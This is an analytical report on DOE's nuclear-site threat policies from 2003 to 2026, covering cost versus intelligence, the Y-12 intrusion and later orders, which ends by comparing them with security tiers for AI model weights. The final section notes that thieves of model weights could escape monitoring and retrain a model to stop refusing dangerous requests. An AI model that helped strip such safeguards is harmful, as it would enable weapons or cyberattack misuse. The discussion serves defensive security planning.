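POGO's evidence varies in strength. GAO later documented the Livermore test and the exemption. The reported size of the 2005 cut and the claim that Pantex and the transport office would stay at a level comparable to the 2004 DBT both come from unnamed sources. Such sources also told POGO that requirements would fall at some sites and that a committee of experts would study what each site needed. Later, GAO confirmed the reductions and Podonsky described the review teams. POGO's sources evidently knew what was in the policy, but its statement cites none of them on why DOE adopted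 it. The charge about motive is therefore an inference from the order of events.

Stockton's rule that DOE relaxed standards it could not meet also has an exception. DOE raised the standard in October 2004, when most sites were still years from meeting the 2003 DBT. At the time, Congress and GAO were pressing DOE for a tougher policy, and DOE had just reviewed the intelligence. The record fits a weaker rule, that expense tended to lower the standard but outside criticism or alarming intelligence could raise it.

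### DOE's reply

Podonsky gave a more innocent explanation of the timing in written answers published by the House Armed Services Committee. He wrote that DOE reviewed the DBT every year and that this review had shown the need for an update. If so, the approaching deadline may have been a coincidence. It may also have been a sensible reason to hurry, since sites would otherwise have kept paying for upgrades that the new policy might make unnecessary.

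His complaint about over-designed defences was partly about waste. According to GAO, guards generally accounted for around 60 percent of NNSA's physical security budget between 2001 and 2014, and a site can have dozens of guard posts and patrols. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time guards even before allowing for leave, sickness and training. DOE wastes those wages every year if the post exists only to help defeat an attack that no terrorist group could mount.

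A policy that ignored cost could leave the country less safe, because money spent on guards can't be spent on other work that reduces the same danger. Terrorists who want highly enriched uranium have no reason to take it from an American site if they can get it more easily elsewhere. In the record of the 2009 hearing, D'Agostino wrote that another $126.5 million would let NNSA remove vulnerable nuclear material from other countries faster. In 2005, security officials had estimated that five DOE sites outside NNSA might need at least three times that amount to meet the 2004 DBT.

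POGO did not dispute that cost matters. Stockton advised DOE to "get the materials out of the sites you can't protect", which would also save money on guards. The two sides disagreed about what standard should apply until the material moved. Exempting a site that DOE was about to empty saved money on upgrades, but a lower standard also makes it cheaper to leave material in place, which weakens the incentive to move it.

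### Did requirements fall?

The charge that DOE lowered the threat to fit its budget combines three claims: that requirements fell, that cost influenced the decision, and that cost rather than intelligence determined it. Requirements could have fallen for reasons other than cost, and cost could have influenced the decision without determining it.

There is little doubt that the 2008 policy lowered requirements from those of the 2005 DBT, which many sites had never met. GAO reported that the policy reduced some requirements, and Podonsky confirmed that DOE no longer required denial for all Category I material.

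The Department of Energy's *FY 2010 Congressional Budget Request* (2009) shows that in May 2009 NNSA was keeping its sites' actual defences at a level consistent with the 2003 DBT while it worked out which upgrades the GSP would require. If the GSP had been weaker than the 2003 DBT in every respect, no upgrades would have been needed. For some sites, the GSP probably set a target lower than the 2005 DBT but higher than their existing defences. At those sites, DOE gave up planned improvements rather than cutting guards.

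Cancelling an upgrade was still a real reduction if the 2005 DBT described the threat correctly, because it left a site no safer than removing an equivalent existing defence would have. But the change of policy did not by itself make any site easier to attack in August 2008 than it had been in July.

### Did cost influence the decision?

DOE re-examined the DBT partly because of the cost of meeting it. Lobsenz wrote that DOE and Congress had "recoiled" at the expense of hiring more guards and making other improvements. At the March 2008 hearing, Podonsky had already linked the re-examination to the cost of compliance.

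After DOE adopted the GSP, Podonsky was more careful about where he mentioned cost. He did not include it among the reasons for the revision that he gave the House Armed Services Committee. He mentioned it only when describing how sites would carry out the policy, where one aim of their plans was to "minimize recurring costs".

Officials should decide what a site must be able to withstand before they look for the cheapest way to achieve it. But the offices that had to pay for the guards also had a say in the policy, and they almost certainly remembered the cost of the 2005 DBT when they considered its replacement.

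GAO later concluded that concerns about cost and productivity, though legitimate, had "at different times been allowed to drive" NNSA's approach to managing and overseeing security, with little data on the benefits. GAO was writing mainly about reforms that began in 2009, so this is evidence about the agency's habits rather than about the GSP itself.

Cost therefore influenced both the decision to reopen the policy and the instructions for carrying it out. No public document directly shows whether cost also changed the assumed number of attackers, their weapons or the protection strategies.

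### What the security budget shows

If DOE lowered the threat to save money, the savings might appear in its accounts. GAO published NNSA's annual budget for physical security, which covers guards, alarms and barriers, control of nuclear material, personnel screening and management. The last column of the table below shows the threat policy in force for most of each fiscal year (October to September).

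| Fiscal year | Budget in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation | Threat policy |
|---|---:|---|
| 2001 | 360 | 1999 DBT |
| 2002 | 457 | 1999 DBT |
| 2003 | 480 | 1999 DBT |
| 2004 | 545 | 2003 DBT |
| 2005 | 616 | 2004 DBT |
| 2006 | 667 | 2005 DBT |
| 2007 | 657 | 2005 DBT |
| 2008 | 728 | 2005 DBT |
| 2009 | 690 | GSP |
| 2010 | 721 | GSP |
| 2011 | 666 | GSP |
| 2012 | 680 | GSP |
| 2013 | 643 | GSP |
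| 2014 | 665 | GSP |

The budget peaked in the year DOE adopted the GSP and was $63 million, or 9 percent, lower by 2014. The timing alone does not show that the GSP caused the decline.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that DOE lowered the threat to fit the budget. The largest early drop in the security budget came in 2009, but DOE had sent Congress its 2009 request by March 2008, five months before it adopted the policy. DOE figures show that spending on alarms, sensors and similar systems fell by $44 million that year and spending on guards by $20 million, while some smaller items rose. The budget went back up in 2010, the first year for which DOE wrote its request with the new policy in place.

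The budget fell by about 9 percent between 2008 and 2014, but consumer prices rose by about 10 percent, so its buying power fell by about 17 percent. NNSA may have lost even more, because guards' wages were rising faster than prices in general. The 2010 budget request mentions union contracts with annual raises of 4 percent or more.

A change in bookkeeping makes the drop in NNSA's security budget after 2008 look bigger than it was. NNSA's laboratories also work for other agencies and outside customers, who pay towards security. Including construction, the security programme came to $799.1 million in 2008, before NNSA subtracted $34 million charged to those customers. For 2010, NNSA requested $749.0 million from Congress and expected to recover another $49.9 million from customers, a total of $798.9 million. Counting customers' payments, NNSA planned to spend almost exactly as much in 2010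 as in 2008.

The table also leaves out spending that a threat policy could affect. GAO noted that the table generally excludes security construction and the transport of nuclear material. One project to improve security at Los Alamos, estimated to cost $222 million, is in the construction budget. The table also omits Hanford and the other sites outside NNSA, so it would not show any savings there.

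Two other changes could together account for the whole decline. If POGO was right that guarding Livermore's material cost about $40 million a year, the material's removal by 2012 could explain nearly two-thirds of the decline. NNSA teams also looked for unnecessary spending at six sites in 2011 and 2012 and identified about $53 million in potential savings. The teams concentrated on measures not directly related to guarding Category I material, so most of these savings would have had little to do with the assumed attacker.

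Some of those savings never materialised, and sites were making their own cuts at the same time. GAO concluded that it was difficult to isolate what NNSA's reforms had contributed to the decline, and the GSP's contribution is difficult to isolate for the same reasons.

The policy's main financial effect was probably to avoid spending that the 2005 DBT would have required, and this would not appear in even a perfect set of accounts. Suppose a site had a budget of $100 million and would have needed $130 million to meet the 2005 DBT, but needed only $110 million to meet the GSP. Its spending would rise by $10 million, even though the new policy saved $20 million. Measuring that saving would require comparing the costs of the two policies at each site, and DOE has not published such a comparison.

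### What Congress heard about savings

DOE did not promise Congress that the GSP would save money. It asked for $13.8 million more for NNSA's security programme, including construction, in 2010 than it had received in 2009. The only sum it tied directly to the change of policy was the $19.3 million in 2009 funding for upgrades to meet the threat policy, less than 3 percent of the programme. It cut this funding to zero because sites had stopped work on the 2005 standard.

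Even the $19.3 million was not clearly a saving, because DOE did not yet know what the GSP would cost. It expected to have estimates for the necessary upgrades by late spring 2009, but the budget request came out in May, so Congress had to consider the first budget under the new policy without knowing what compliance would cost.

Other parts of the request went up. DOE wanted $24.3 million more for guards, about $17 million of which would have gone to 4 percent raises, and $12.6 million more for managing the programme, partly to analyse sites' weaknesses under the GSP.

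The plans for later years give the critics a better argument. DOE projected about $750 million a year through 2014, enough to keep sites at a level consistent with the 2003 DBT, before it had worked out what the new policy required. Setting a budget first gives officials a reason to interpret the requirements to fit it. But these projections were partly placeholders. DOE said its plans for the whole weapons programme continued current activities until the new administration had reviewed its nuclear policy.

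At the May 2009 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee's strategic forces subcommittee, its chairman, Ellen Tauscher, asked how the GSP would affect NNSA's security investments. Michael Turner, the senior Republican, asked what had driven the change and warned that there was "no margin for error". Neither accused DOE of fitting the threat to the budget. When Turner returned to the subject near the end of the hearing, he said only that members should learn more about the policy.

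Podonsky's written explanation did not estimate what the policy would save or cost. He assured the members that NNSA would fund "an acceptable level of security", even at the expense of other missions. But DOE's own policy helps define what is acceptable, so the department could keep that promise either by finding more money or by requiring less security.

In a defence law for fiscal year 2008, Congress had already required NNSA to assess the risks to its sites and report how it ranked investments in physical and cyber security. After the hearing, D'Agostino wrote that NNSA had completed a plan for each, but both were still under review.

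Congress does not seem to have used the new policy as an opportunity to cut security funding. NNSA's 2010 budget for physical security was about $21 million more than DOE had requested for the same activities. Some legislators had criticised DOE for setting its standards too low, but according to Lobsenz, Congress had also balked at the cost of higher ones.

### Did cost outweigh the intelligence?

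The most serious version of the charge is that DOE would have kept the 2005 standard if it had had enough money. The sequence of events POGO describes is consistent with that, but it would have been much the same if DOE had based the change on intelligence.

Officials who set a standard soon after a terrible attack are likely to set it too high. Such a standard is expensive, and many sites fail to meet it. As better intelligence arrives, analysts conclude that the standard was exaggerated, and officials lower it. An observer without access to the intelligence would see only a costly standard, missed deadlines and then a cut.

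The order of events is still some evidence that the budget determined the threat level, because that order is more likely in a department that follows its budget than in one that follows intelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it had an 80 percent chance of happening in the first kind of department and a 50 percent chance in the second. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance that the budget determined the threat level at about 62 percent, which is reason for suspicion but well short of proof.

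As far as the public record shows, both budget pressure and intelligence supported a lower standard in 2008, so the GSP does not show which mattered more. Decisions made when the two conflicted would be more informative. In 2004 the intelligence review and outside critics supported a higher standard, and DOE raised it even though a lower one would have saved money. Thirteen months later it reportedly reduced the assumed attacking force at most sites without announcing any new intelligence. The 2005 cut is therefore better evidence than the GSP that DOE lowered the threat to fit the budget.

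Several facts suggest that DOE did not lower the threat only to save money. GAO attributed the reductions to updated intelligence, and a 2011 assessment also rated terrorists as less capable than the GSP assumed. DOE reportedly kept the highest level at Pantex and the transport office, though it would have had reason to lower the level there too if it had only wanted savings. Nine months after adopting the GSP, DOE still had no estimate of its cost, so it can't have tailored the policy precisely to a budget, although officials may have had a rough idea of what they could afford.

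Money could still have played a smaller role. If the intelligence supported a range of numbers, officials could have chosen the low end because it was cheaper and still said truthfully that the number was based on intelligence. Settling the question would require the dated drafts of the order, the intelligence assessments available when each was written, and any cost estimates that circulated with them. DOE has released none of these. The public evidence shows that requirements fell and that cost was one reason for reopening the policy, but it doesn't prove that cost outweighed intelligence.

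### Lowering the threat or accepting the risk

DOE had two ways to stop paying for upgrades it could not afford. It could assume a smaller attacking force, or keep the larger one and have a senior official accept that some sites would probably lose to it. The sites would be the same either way, but the choice would affect how much the people who pay for security could find out.

Take an invented site whose guards can defeat eight attackers but not twelve. Upgrades to deal with twelve would cost $30 million a year.

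| | DOE assumes eight attackers | DOE assumes twelve and accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Guards on duty | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Site's official status | Meets the standard | Falls short of the standard |
| Assessed risk | Low | Higher |
| Who decides | Officials who approve the policy, for many sites at once | A senior official, for this site |
| What the budget can show | No need for upgrades | An unfunded need of $30 million a year |
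| What a reader may miss | The guards would probably lose to twelve | Twelve may be an exaggeration |

If DOE accepts the risk openly, legislators with security clearances can see the danger and the cost of removing it. They may decide that $30 million is too much, but they know what danger would remain. If DOE instead assumes eight attackers, neither the danger nor the cost appears in the documents they would normally read. Something similar happened in the 2010 request, where the line for threat-policy upgrades fell to zero while DOE was still working out which upgrades it needed.

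Accepting risk can also mislead people. If a site is officially unprepared for twelve attackers but no group could really bring that many, Congress may spend $30 million a year correcting a shortfall that doesn't exist. Podonsky thought DOE had been wasting money in much this way.

An accepted risk is also not necessarily public. DOE's risk ratings are classified, and the waiver at Y-12 became public through POGO. The decision to accept a risk may also rest with managers who have an interest in the outcome, because they have to find the money for any corrections. Podonsky told the House Armed Services Committee that his inspectors only advised, and that the managers responsible for a site decided whether to accept findings, correct weaknesses and manage risk.

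DOE was right to stop planning for the larger force if its analysts no longer considered it credible. If they still considered it credible but too expensive to defend against, DOE should have kept the larger number and recorded the risk. A policy that contains only the final number does not show which view the analysts held.

DOE could have recorded both the intelligence estimate and the size of the force that sites had to defeat, and explained any gap between them. Congress could have read both numbers in classified form. The public could have learned whether the standard was below the estimate without seeing either number, much as GAO had compared the two in 2004.

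DOE weighs cost against security publicly when the subject is less sensitive. At the 2009 hearing, Podonsky opposed making the contractors' guards federal employees. He said DOE had studied the idea and concluded that it would not improve security for the money it would cost. Members of Congress could challenge that conclusion because they knew the option and DOE's reasons for rejecting it.

DOE combined a smaller assumed attacking force with greater acceptance of risk. While it was putting the GSP into effect, the department told Congress that NNSA would make more use of "risk acceptance methodologies" and defer investments where the risk was already acceptable. A smaller assumed force lowers the calculated risk, so more investments qualify for deferral. DOE can then save money both because sites need fewer upgrades to comply and because the remaining upgrades look less urgent. These savings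 are sound if the assumed force is realistic, but if it is too small, the same error leads DOE to require too few upgrades and gives the official who approves deferrals a risk rating that is too low.

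## The policy in practice and its replacement, 2009 to 2026

DOE gave its sites no deadline for meeting the GSP. In January 2010, seventeen months after the policy came out, GAO reported that most sites had stopped work on the 2005 DBT and were still working out what the new policy required. DOE required them to keep meeting the 2003 DBT, so most guards were still preparing for an attacking force that DOE had decided in October 2004 was too small.

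The same GAO report gives the plainest public description of how the assumed attackers changed in 2008. GAO called the GSP conceptually identical to the earlier DBTs, but wrote that its terrorist force was "generally smaller and less capable" than the one in the 2005 DBT. DOE had therefore assumed a weaker attack as well as easing the protection strategy at some sites. Podonsky had told Congress only that DOE had restructured the numbers. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, which fits POGO's report that Pantex and the transport office would stay at a higher level.

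### Which sites had met which standard

GAO looked at the six sites that DOE expected to hold Category I material for the foreseeable future: Los Alamos, Y-12, Pantex, Nevada, Savannah River and Idaho. It left out Hanford, Livermore and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where DOE was removing or disposing of the material.

One site, which GAO did not name, had finished its work for the 2005 DBT on schedule and had an approved security plan to match. It was probably Pantex or Savannah River, since DOE had forecast in 2008 that both would finish that year, and the other must have missed its date.

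The remaining sites had approved plans for the 2003 DBT. DOE had told Congress in 2007 that all its sites could meet that standard, and GAO checked this claim by looking for an approved plan and an independent inspection that had tested it. Inspectors had visited almost all of the sites, and the guards had usually performed well. At one site, in 2008, they were rated "needs improvement", meaning they only partly met the site's protection needs or gave questionable assurance of meeting them. Guards at Livermore, a different site, received a lower rating the same year.

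GAO's 2010 account of the 2003 DBT describes stricter protection requirements than its 2004 account. In the 2004 account, containment was enough at sites without an improvised nuclear device concern. In the 2010 account, most sites had to practise denial, which meant that guards had to keep attackers from touching a weapon or having enough time to do harm with other Category I material. DOE ordered immediate security improvements at these sites in April 2004, which may explain the difference. If so, sites in 2010 were using a later, stricter protection strategy against the attackers defined in the 2003 DBT.

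The GSP had no compliance deadline for sites to miss, so nobody had to ask a senior official for an extension or explain a shortfall to Congress. Y-12 had still not fully complied in 2011, three years after DOE adopted the policy. Leaving out a deadline was defensible because DOE did not yet know what the GSP would cost, its Scenario Development Review Team still had to go through each site's scenarios, and sites had missed the deadlines for earlier policies.

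DOE issued three different threat policies, in 2004, 2005 and 2008, while it was still retraining the guards who had to carry them out. A classified DOE review in 2004 had found that the guards were more concerned with industrial security and keeping order than with preparing to fight a paramilitary force. DOE responded with the "elite force" proposal, which it later renamed the Tactical Response Force, with harder fitness and weapons tests and more training in fighting as a unit. One site had been working on this since 2004, but others did not plan to finish until the end of fiscal year 2011. The guards' unions feared that older members would fail the new tests and lose their jobs before they could retire, which contributed to a 44-day strike at Pantex in 2007.

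### A weaker terrorist, in draft

Congress had asked for outside advice on whether NNSA could calculate its security risks better. In *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011), a National Academies committee concluded that more precise or more quantitative risk assessment would not solve the problem of balancing security against cost. This was mainly because nobody has a comprehensive basis for listing the strategies a creative and deliberate attacker might use, or for estimating how likely each one is. On this view, officials have to use judgement to choose how many attackers to plan for. The committee thought structured ways of thinking about risk could still help NNSA understand its weaknesses and decide where to spend money.

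In the same year, DOE and the Department of Defense updated the Nuclear Security Threat Capabilities Assessment, drawing on historical precedents and plausible scenarios. The updated assessment rated terrorists as less capable than the GSP assumed.

This assessment is some of the best evidence that DOE was right to lower its standard in 2008. In 2014, however, GAO listed the update among several efforts that were "at least partly intended" to find and remove unnecessary security costs, which weakens that evidence. Analysts can look for savings and still report honestly on terrorists, but an assessment that began partly as a search for savings is not an independent check on whether DOE had been fitting its threat policy to its budget. The second department that took part also guards nuclear weapons and would also save money if the threat were smaller.

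HSS then began drafting a revision of the GSP. HSS and NNSA officials said the draft covered a broader range of threats from people other than terrorists and would have let Category I sites prepare for a less demanding terrorist attack. In the undated notice proposing to adjust the attackers' numbers and capabilities, DOE did not state whether they would rise or fall. If the notice belongs to this draft, DOE was proposing to lower the numbers again.

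Before the draft was approved, NNSA's security office started assessing some sites against the attackers it described and looking for protection those sites could do without. In December 2011 the head of that office sent a memo directing Y-12 to suspend further work towards full compliance with the GSP. He wrote that the work would probably be unnecessary once DOE revised the policy, and that it would complicate plans to cut the plant's guard force substantially.

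Y-12 had stopped working towards the standard in force because its managers expected a lower one. It makes sense not to build defences that a new policy will soon make redundant, but DOE never issued the policy as drafted. The site had been in a similar position in 2006, when it was excused from the 2005 DBT until a new building was ready.

### The intrusion at Y-12

In July 2012 three protesters got into Y-12 and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium before guards stopped them. The plant halted operations for two weeks. DOE's Inspector General called the intrusion unprecedented and attributed it to several failures: staff had not maintained critical security equipment, responded properly to alarms or understood the security procedures.

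GAO's 2014 report describes how the plant had reached that state. The alarms produced many false and nuisance alerts, and broken equipment went unrepaired for long periods. The contractor's system for monitoring its own performance, which NNSA had certified, did not track false alarm rates or equipment maintenance. The contractor also left known problems out of its quarterly reports to headquarters. NNSA's own officials at the plant knew about the prolonged outages but did nothing until after the intrusion.

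False alarms are dangerous because they make ignoring an alarm nearly always the right decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's sensors give 100 false alarms a day and a real intruder comes once in ten years. A guard who assumes every alarm is false will be wrong only once in about 365,000 alarms.

Outside inspectors might have noticed, but DOE had cut back on inspections. From 2010 to 2012, HSS replaced its comprehensive inspections of NNSA sites with narrower reviews, partly so that its staff could help with a programme of security reforms. NNSA's field offices also did fewer inspections and relied more on the contractors' self-inspections, an approach known as "hands-off, eyes-on". HSS resumed comprehensive inspections in a reduced form in April 2012, but did not inspect Y-12 until August, after the protesters had broken in.

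One warning came in March 2012, four months before the intrusion, when NNSA officials watched the Y-12 contractor inspect itself and concluded that it was not testing motion sensors outside one facility rigorously enough. The contractor had used the flexibility in NNSA's new security policies to exempt itself from the stricter test. Other NNSA officials at the site decided that this was not a vulnerability.

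### Did the threat policy contribute?

The size of the attacking force that DOE assumed cannot explain why three protesters got so far into Y-12. Every DOE policy since 1999 had required the site to be able to defeat a group of armed and trained terrorists, and the DBT had also covered activists. Planning for a larger force under the GSP would not have fixed broken cameras or guards' failure to take alarms seriously.

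The usual formula for effectiveness multiplies the chance that guards interrupt intruders in time by the chance that they win the fight. The assumed attacker mostly affects the chance of winning, while Y-12's failures affected the chance of interrupting intruders in time. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| Invented case | Chance of interrupting in time | Chance of winning | Overall effectiveness |
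|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarms work; strong attackers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Alarms neglected; strong attackers | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Alarms neglected; strong attackers; many more guards | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Alarms neglected; three unarmed protesters | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Adding guards barely helps in the third row, because the guards still don't know that anyone is there. The protesters in the last row succeed slightly less often than the strong attackers in the second, but they would still get through more than half the time. An analyst who took the alarms' performance from their specifications would put this site in the first row, whatever force the policy assumed.

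There is a weaker case that the policy contributed indirectly. Y-12 had cut its guard force before the intrusion and was planning further cuts, which the December 2011 memo had linked to the expected policy. GAO concluded that NNSA "may have encouraged increased risks" by telling the site to stop working towards the GSP. But officials in NNSA's security office said that security improvements made since 2008 had allowed at least some of the cuts, and GAO did not connect the suspended work to any of the equipment that failed. The evidence does not show that the missing guards or upgrades would have stopped the protesters.

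The focus on terrorists may also have mattered. GAO found in 2010 that guards at the six main sites had not made an unassisted arrest under their federal authority for more than 25 years. Their last such arrests were of nine trespassers at Pantex in 1981 and 1983. DOE had since been training its guards to fight a paramilitary force, so few of them can have dealt with protesters.

Cost pressure is a more likely common cause. The leader of a task force that NNSA set up after the intrusion told a House subcommittee in March 2013 that the agency's leaders had let a culture develop that put containing costs first, "to the detriment" of security. Such a culture could lead managers both to hope for a smaller assumed attacker and to tolerate broken equipment. Yet the other sites worked under the same threat policy and the same headquarters. HSS reviewed them afterwards and concluded that the conditions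 behind the intrusion were concentrated at Y-12, that all Category I sites had adequate protection against terrorists, and that a similar intrusion was unlikely at the other NNSA sites.

After the intrusion, NNSA cancelled the planned cuts to Y-12's guards and temporarily increased patrols. The company that ran the plant took over the guard force, which a separate contractor had supplied. NNSA began withdrawing its own security policies and going back to DOE's. It also reorganised its headquarters security office twice in less than a year, the second time largely undoing the first. In February 2014 DOE announced that it would split up HSS so that separate offices would handle policy and inspections.

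HSS also halted the draft revision of the GSP and started reworking it to account for Y-12 and other recent incidents. DOE had not issued a new policy by March 2014.

### The design basis threat returns

DOE replaced the GSP with Order 470.3C on 23 November 2016, after more than eight years, and went back to the old title, "Design Basis Threat". The order is secret, and DOE has not explained publicly why it restored a name that Podonsky had considered misleading.

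DOE has also not made public whether the new order assumed a larger or smaller attacking force than the GSP. DOE had begun the revision expecting weaker terrorists and lower costs. In April 2017, however, GAO reported that the order might require new or different security for some facilities and materials, and that most sites would need significant time and resources to meet it. Officials in DOE's cleanup office called it a substantial update, though they expected it to affect their own sites much less than others. These accounts suggest that the order did more than reduce requirements. They do not prove that it assumed more attackers, because a site has to repeat its vulnerability assessment and rewrite its security plan even when a new policy is easier to meet.

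DOE was more careful about timing than it had been in 2008. Within 180 days, each site had to tell the responsible under secretary that it complied or submit a timeline for developing an implementation plan, though the plan itself could come later. Officials told GAO that planning and making the changes might take two years or more, and the cleanup office assumed three to five in its briefings. Funding was part of the reason. By the autumn of 2016, DOE had largely written its fiscal year 2018 budget request, so it could not budget for a problem that a site identified then until fiscal year 2019.

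If sites realistically need three to five years to meet a new threat policy, they could not have caught up between 2003 and 2008, when DOE changed its policy every year or two. The GSP remained in force long enough for them to catch up.

Since 2013, the law had required DOE to certify to Congress every year that sites with Category I or II material were secure and met its standards. DOE certified all of them for 2014 and 2015. GAO found that both reports were more than seven months late and that the 2015 report gave no date or result for the latest vulnerability assessment at three of the four sites outside NNSA. The assessments existed, and DOE supplied the details when GAO asked.

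GAO also found that many sites besides Y-12 had outdated alarms and sensors that needed constant maintenance. NNSA thought it might need more than $1 billion over ten years to replace essential security infrastructure, and was writing a plan. The rest of DOE had no such plan. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had hoped to avoid some of this spending by getting rid of its Category I material by 2014, but the date had slipped to 2023 and might slip to 2027.

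At some sites, the category of the material was unsettled. A site that puts its material in too low a category can be underprotected even if DOE has assumed the right number of attackers. Under a 2011 order on nuclear material accounting, sites might have to move some material up from Category II to Category I and pay for stronger protection. Sites were supposed to have implementation plans within six months, but the Deputy Secretary allowed a delay until 2018 at one site with more urgent security problems. Congress had not received a full account of the vulnerabilities this might leave.

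### Drones

When DOE wrote the 2016 order, its security office did not think a drone attack on a site was likely. Training scenarios under the order assumed that attackers might use drones to watch a site beforehand, but not as weapons. Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported this in 2019, citing a review by DOE's Inspector General.

Intelligence agencies told the security office about a possible change in the threat on 18 October 2017. The office asked DOE's intelligence staff to analyse the information and drafted a revision to the order. It told the Inspector General that the revision could be ready by 30 September 2019. DOE approved the revision on 9 September 2020, nearly three years after the first warning.

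The delay mattered because contractors relied on the order to decide which threats to prepare for. Security managers at Y-12 and Idaho said that their guards would respond appropriately to a drone, but that they would generally train and test for one only if DOE issued guidance treating drones as a means of attack. Sites may therefore do no training or testing for a threat until DOE adds it to the policy.

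NNSA began preparing for drones before the policy required it to. It gave its sites guidance on responding to them and began installing systems to detect and intercept them at four sites with special nuclear material. Los Alamos had the first system by November 2018. The DBT did not prevent a programme office from preparing for more than the minimum, but the office had to find the money without a requirement to justify it.

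The 2020 revision, known as Change 1, added a drone scenario. Hojnacke (2021), the director of DOE's Office of Security Policy, told contractors in *Office of Security Policy Update* that it also reflected the latest intelligence and modified the "graded threat axis", which presumably sets how the assumed attack varies with the target. The revision also changed how sites report the effectiveness of their defences and set common thresholds across DOE for harmful releases of radioactive and chemical material. In 2004, GAO had criticised the radiological test for counting only acute doses and had found no usable standard for chemicals. The new thresholds are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they meet those criticisms.

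By then DOE was also sorting what it protected into numbered protection levels. The slides include levels 2 to 7, which are finer than the four categories of special nuclear material and also cover chemical hazards.

DOE soon started another revision. The planned topics included a separate drone scenario for protection levels 2 to 4, vehicle bombs, the graded threat axis again, and who may accept a security risk (Hojnacke, *Office of Security Policy Update*, 2023). DOE hoped to approve the revision in November 2023 but approved it on 23 February 2024. *DOE O 470.3C Chg 2 (LtdChg), Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (Department of Energy, 2024) has a controlled unclassified version as well as a secret one, so people without a clearance can be allowed to read part of the policy.

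### One baseline for the weapons sites

In December 2024 the Department of Energy issued a security planning order that applied the DBT across the department. Under the order, which lasted less than 20 months, sites had to carry out vulnerability assessments wherever the DBT required them, and only officials with authority under the DBT could accept a security risk.

Its replacement, Order 470.7, came out on 5 August 2026 and cancelled eight security orders on subjects from guard forces to nuclear material accounting. The Department of Energy (DOE) wanted to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with decisions based on the risk at each site, and to remove expense and delay that it thought were holding back its work. The order keeps the DBT but greatly narrows its reach. The DBT is still the baseline for planning at NNSA, but every other part of DOE must develop its own description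 of the attackers its sites might face, including their numbers, capabilities, equipment and tactics, and decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Department of Energy (2025) had already issued a separate security order for its Office of Nuclear Energy the previous August. That order also relied on a security plan for each site and allowed only federal officials to accept risk.

This goes further than the 2008 GSP, which gave sites more freedom in choosing scenarios but still defined the attackers for the whole department. Now two sites can hold similar material and plan for different attackers, depending on which office runs them. The change affects major sites too. In 2017, four sites outside NNSA, including Idaho and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, held Category I or II material.

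DOE has a respectable argument for the change. In 2007 Podonsky had complained that the intelligence behind the DBT was generic and had asked for an analysis of each site. A remote reactor laboratory and a warhead plant may well face different dangers, and local officials know their sites best. An office can also respond to a new threat, such as drones, without waiting years for headquarters to revise a secret order. Order 470.7 allows sites to operate drones or defences against them where they have identified a risk and their programme office approves.

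The weakness is that, outside NNSA, the same designated federal official may approve the findings about the threat, approve the security plan based on them, and accept the remaining risk. DOE's policy office reviews the plans for consistency with the requirements but does not approve them. When DOE set one size of attacking force for the whole department, the offices that had to pay for security could argue for a smaller one, but others could object. Now an official who is short of money can assume a smaller force at a single site, and there is no department-wide figure to compare it with.

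DOE tried something similar between 2009 and 2012, when NNSA replaced some of the department's rules with more flexible ones and let sites make more of their own decisions. It reversed course after the intrusion at Y-12. Unlike the earlier approach, the new order allows only federal officials to accept risk. Before the intrusion, NNSA had let contractors accept some risks themselves, and HSS later said the Y-12 contractor's authority to make security decisions appeared "unconstrained". But federal officials at Y-12 had also known about the broken equipment. Whether the new arrangement works will depend heavily on independent inspections, which DOE cut back last time.

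The change will reach sites gradually because old requirements stay in a contract until DOE amends it. For example, DOE added Order 470.7 to the contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory outside NNSA, on 18 August 2026, but the contract still lists the 2024 version of the DBT.

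## Setting protection tiers for AI model weights by capability

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models face a problem similar to DOE's. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires during training, which determine what it can do. The company stores them as files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model. A thief would escape the company's monitoring and could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the model can help design a biological weapon or break into well-defended networks, the thief could use it to do so.

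Several developers have therefore begun to require stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. Some tie their rules to security levels devised at RAND, a US research organisation. The comparisons with DOE's policies below are this report's own, and neither RAND nor the developers have endorsed them.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out protection levels by sorting attackers into five classes and describing the defences that would probably stop each one.

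| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the most capable attackers as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

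A RAND security level works much like a DBT, since both define adequate protection as protection that can defeat a specified attacker. RAND has published its descriptions of attackers, whereas DOE keeps its own secret.

RAND's levels do not specify which models need which protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation. It calls its framework conditional rather than prescriptive, meaning that the framework describes what it would probably take to keep a given secret from a given attacker. A developer still has to decide which attacker to plan for, as DOE does when it grades the threat.

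### How three developers link security to capability

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, found that 11 developers' policies cover weight security and nine include capability thresholds. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI's policies include both but connect them in different ways.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a recommended security level for each of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it raised the level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". According to a newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

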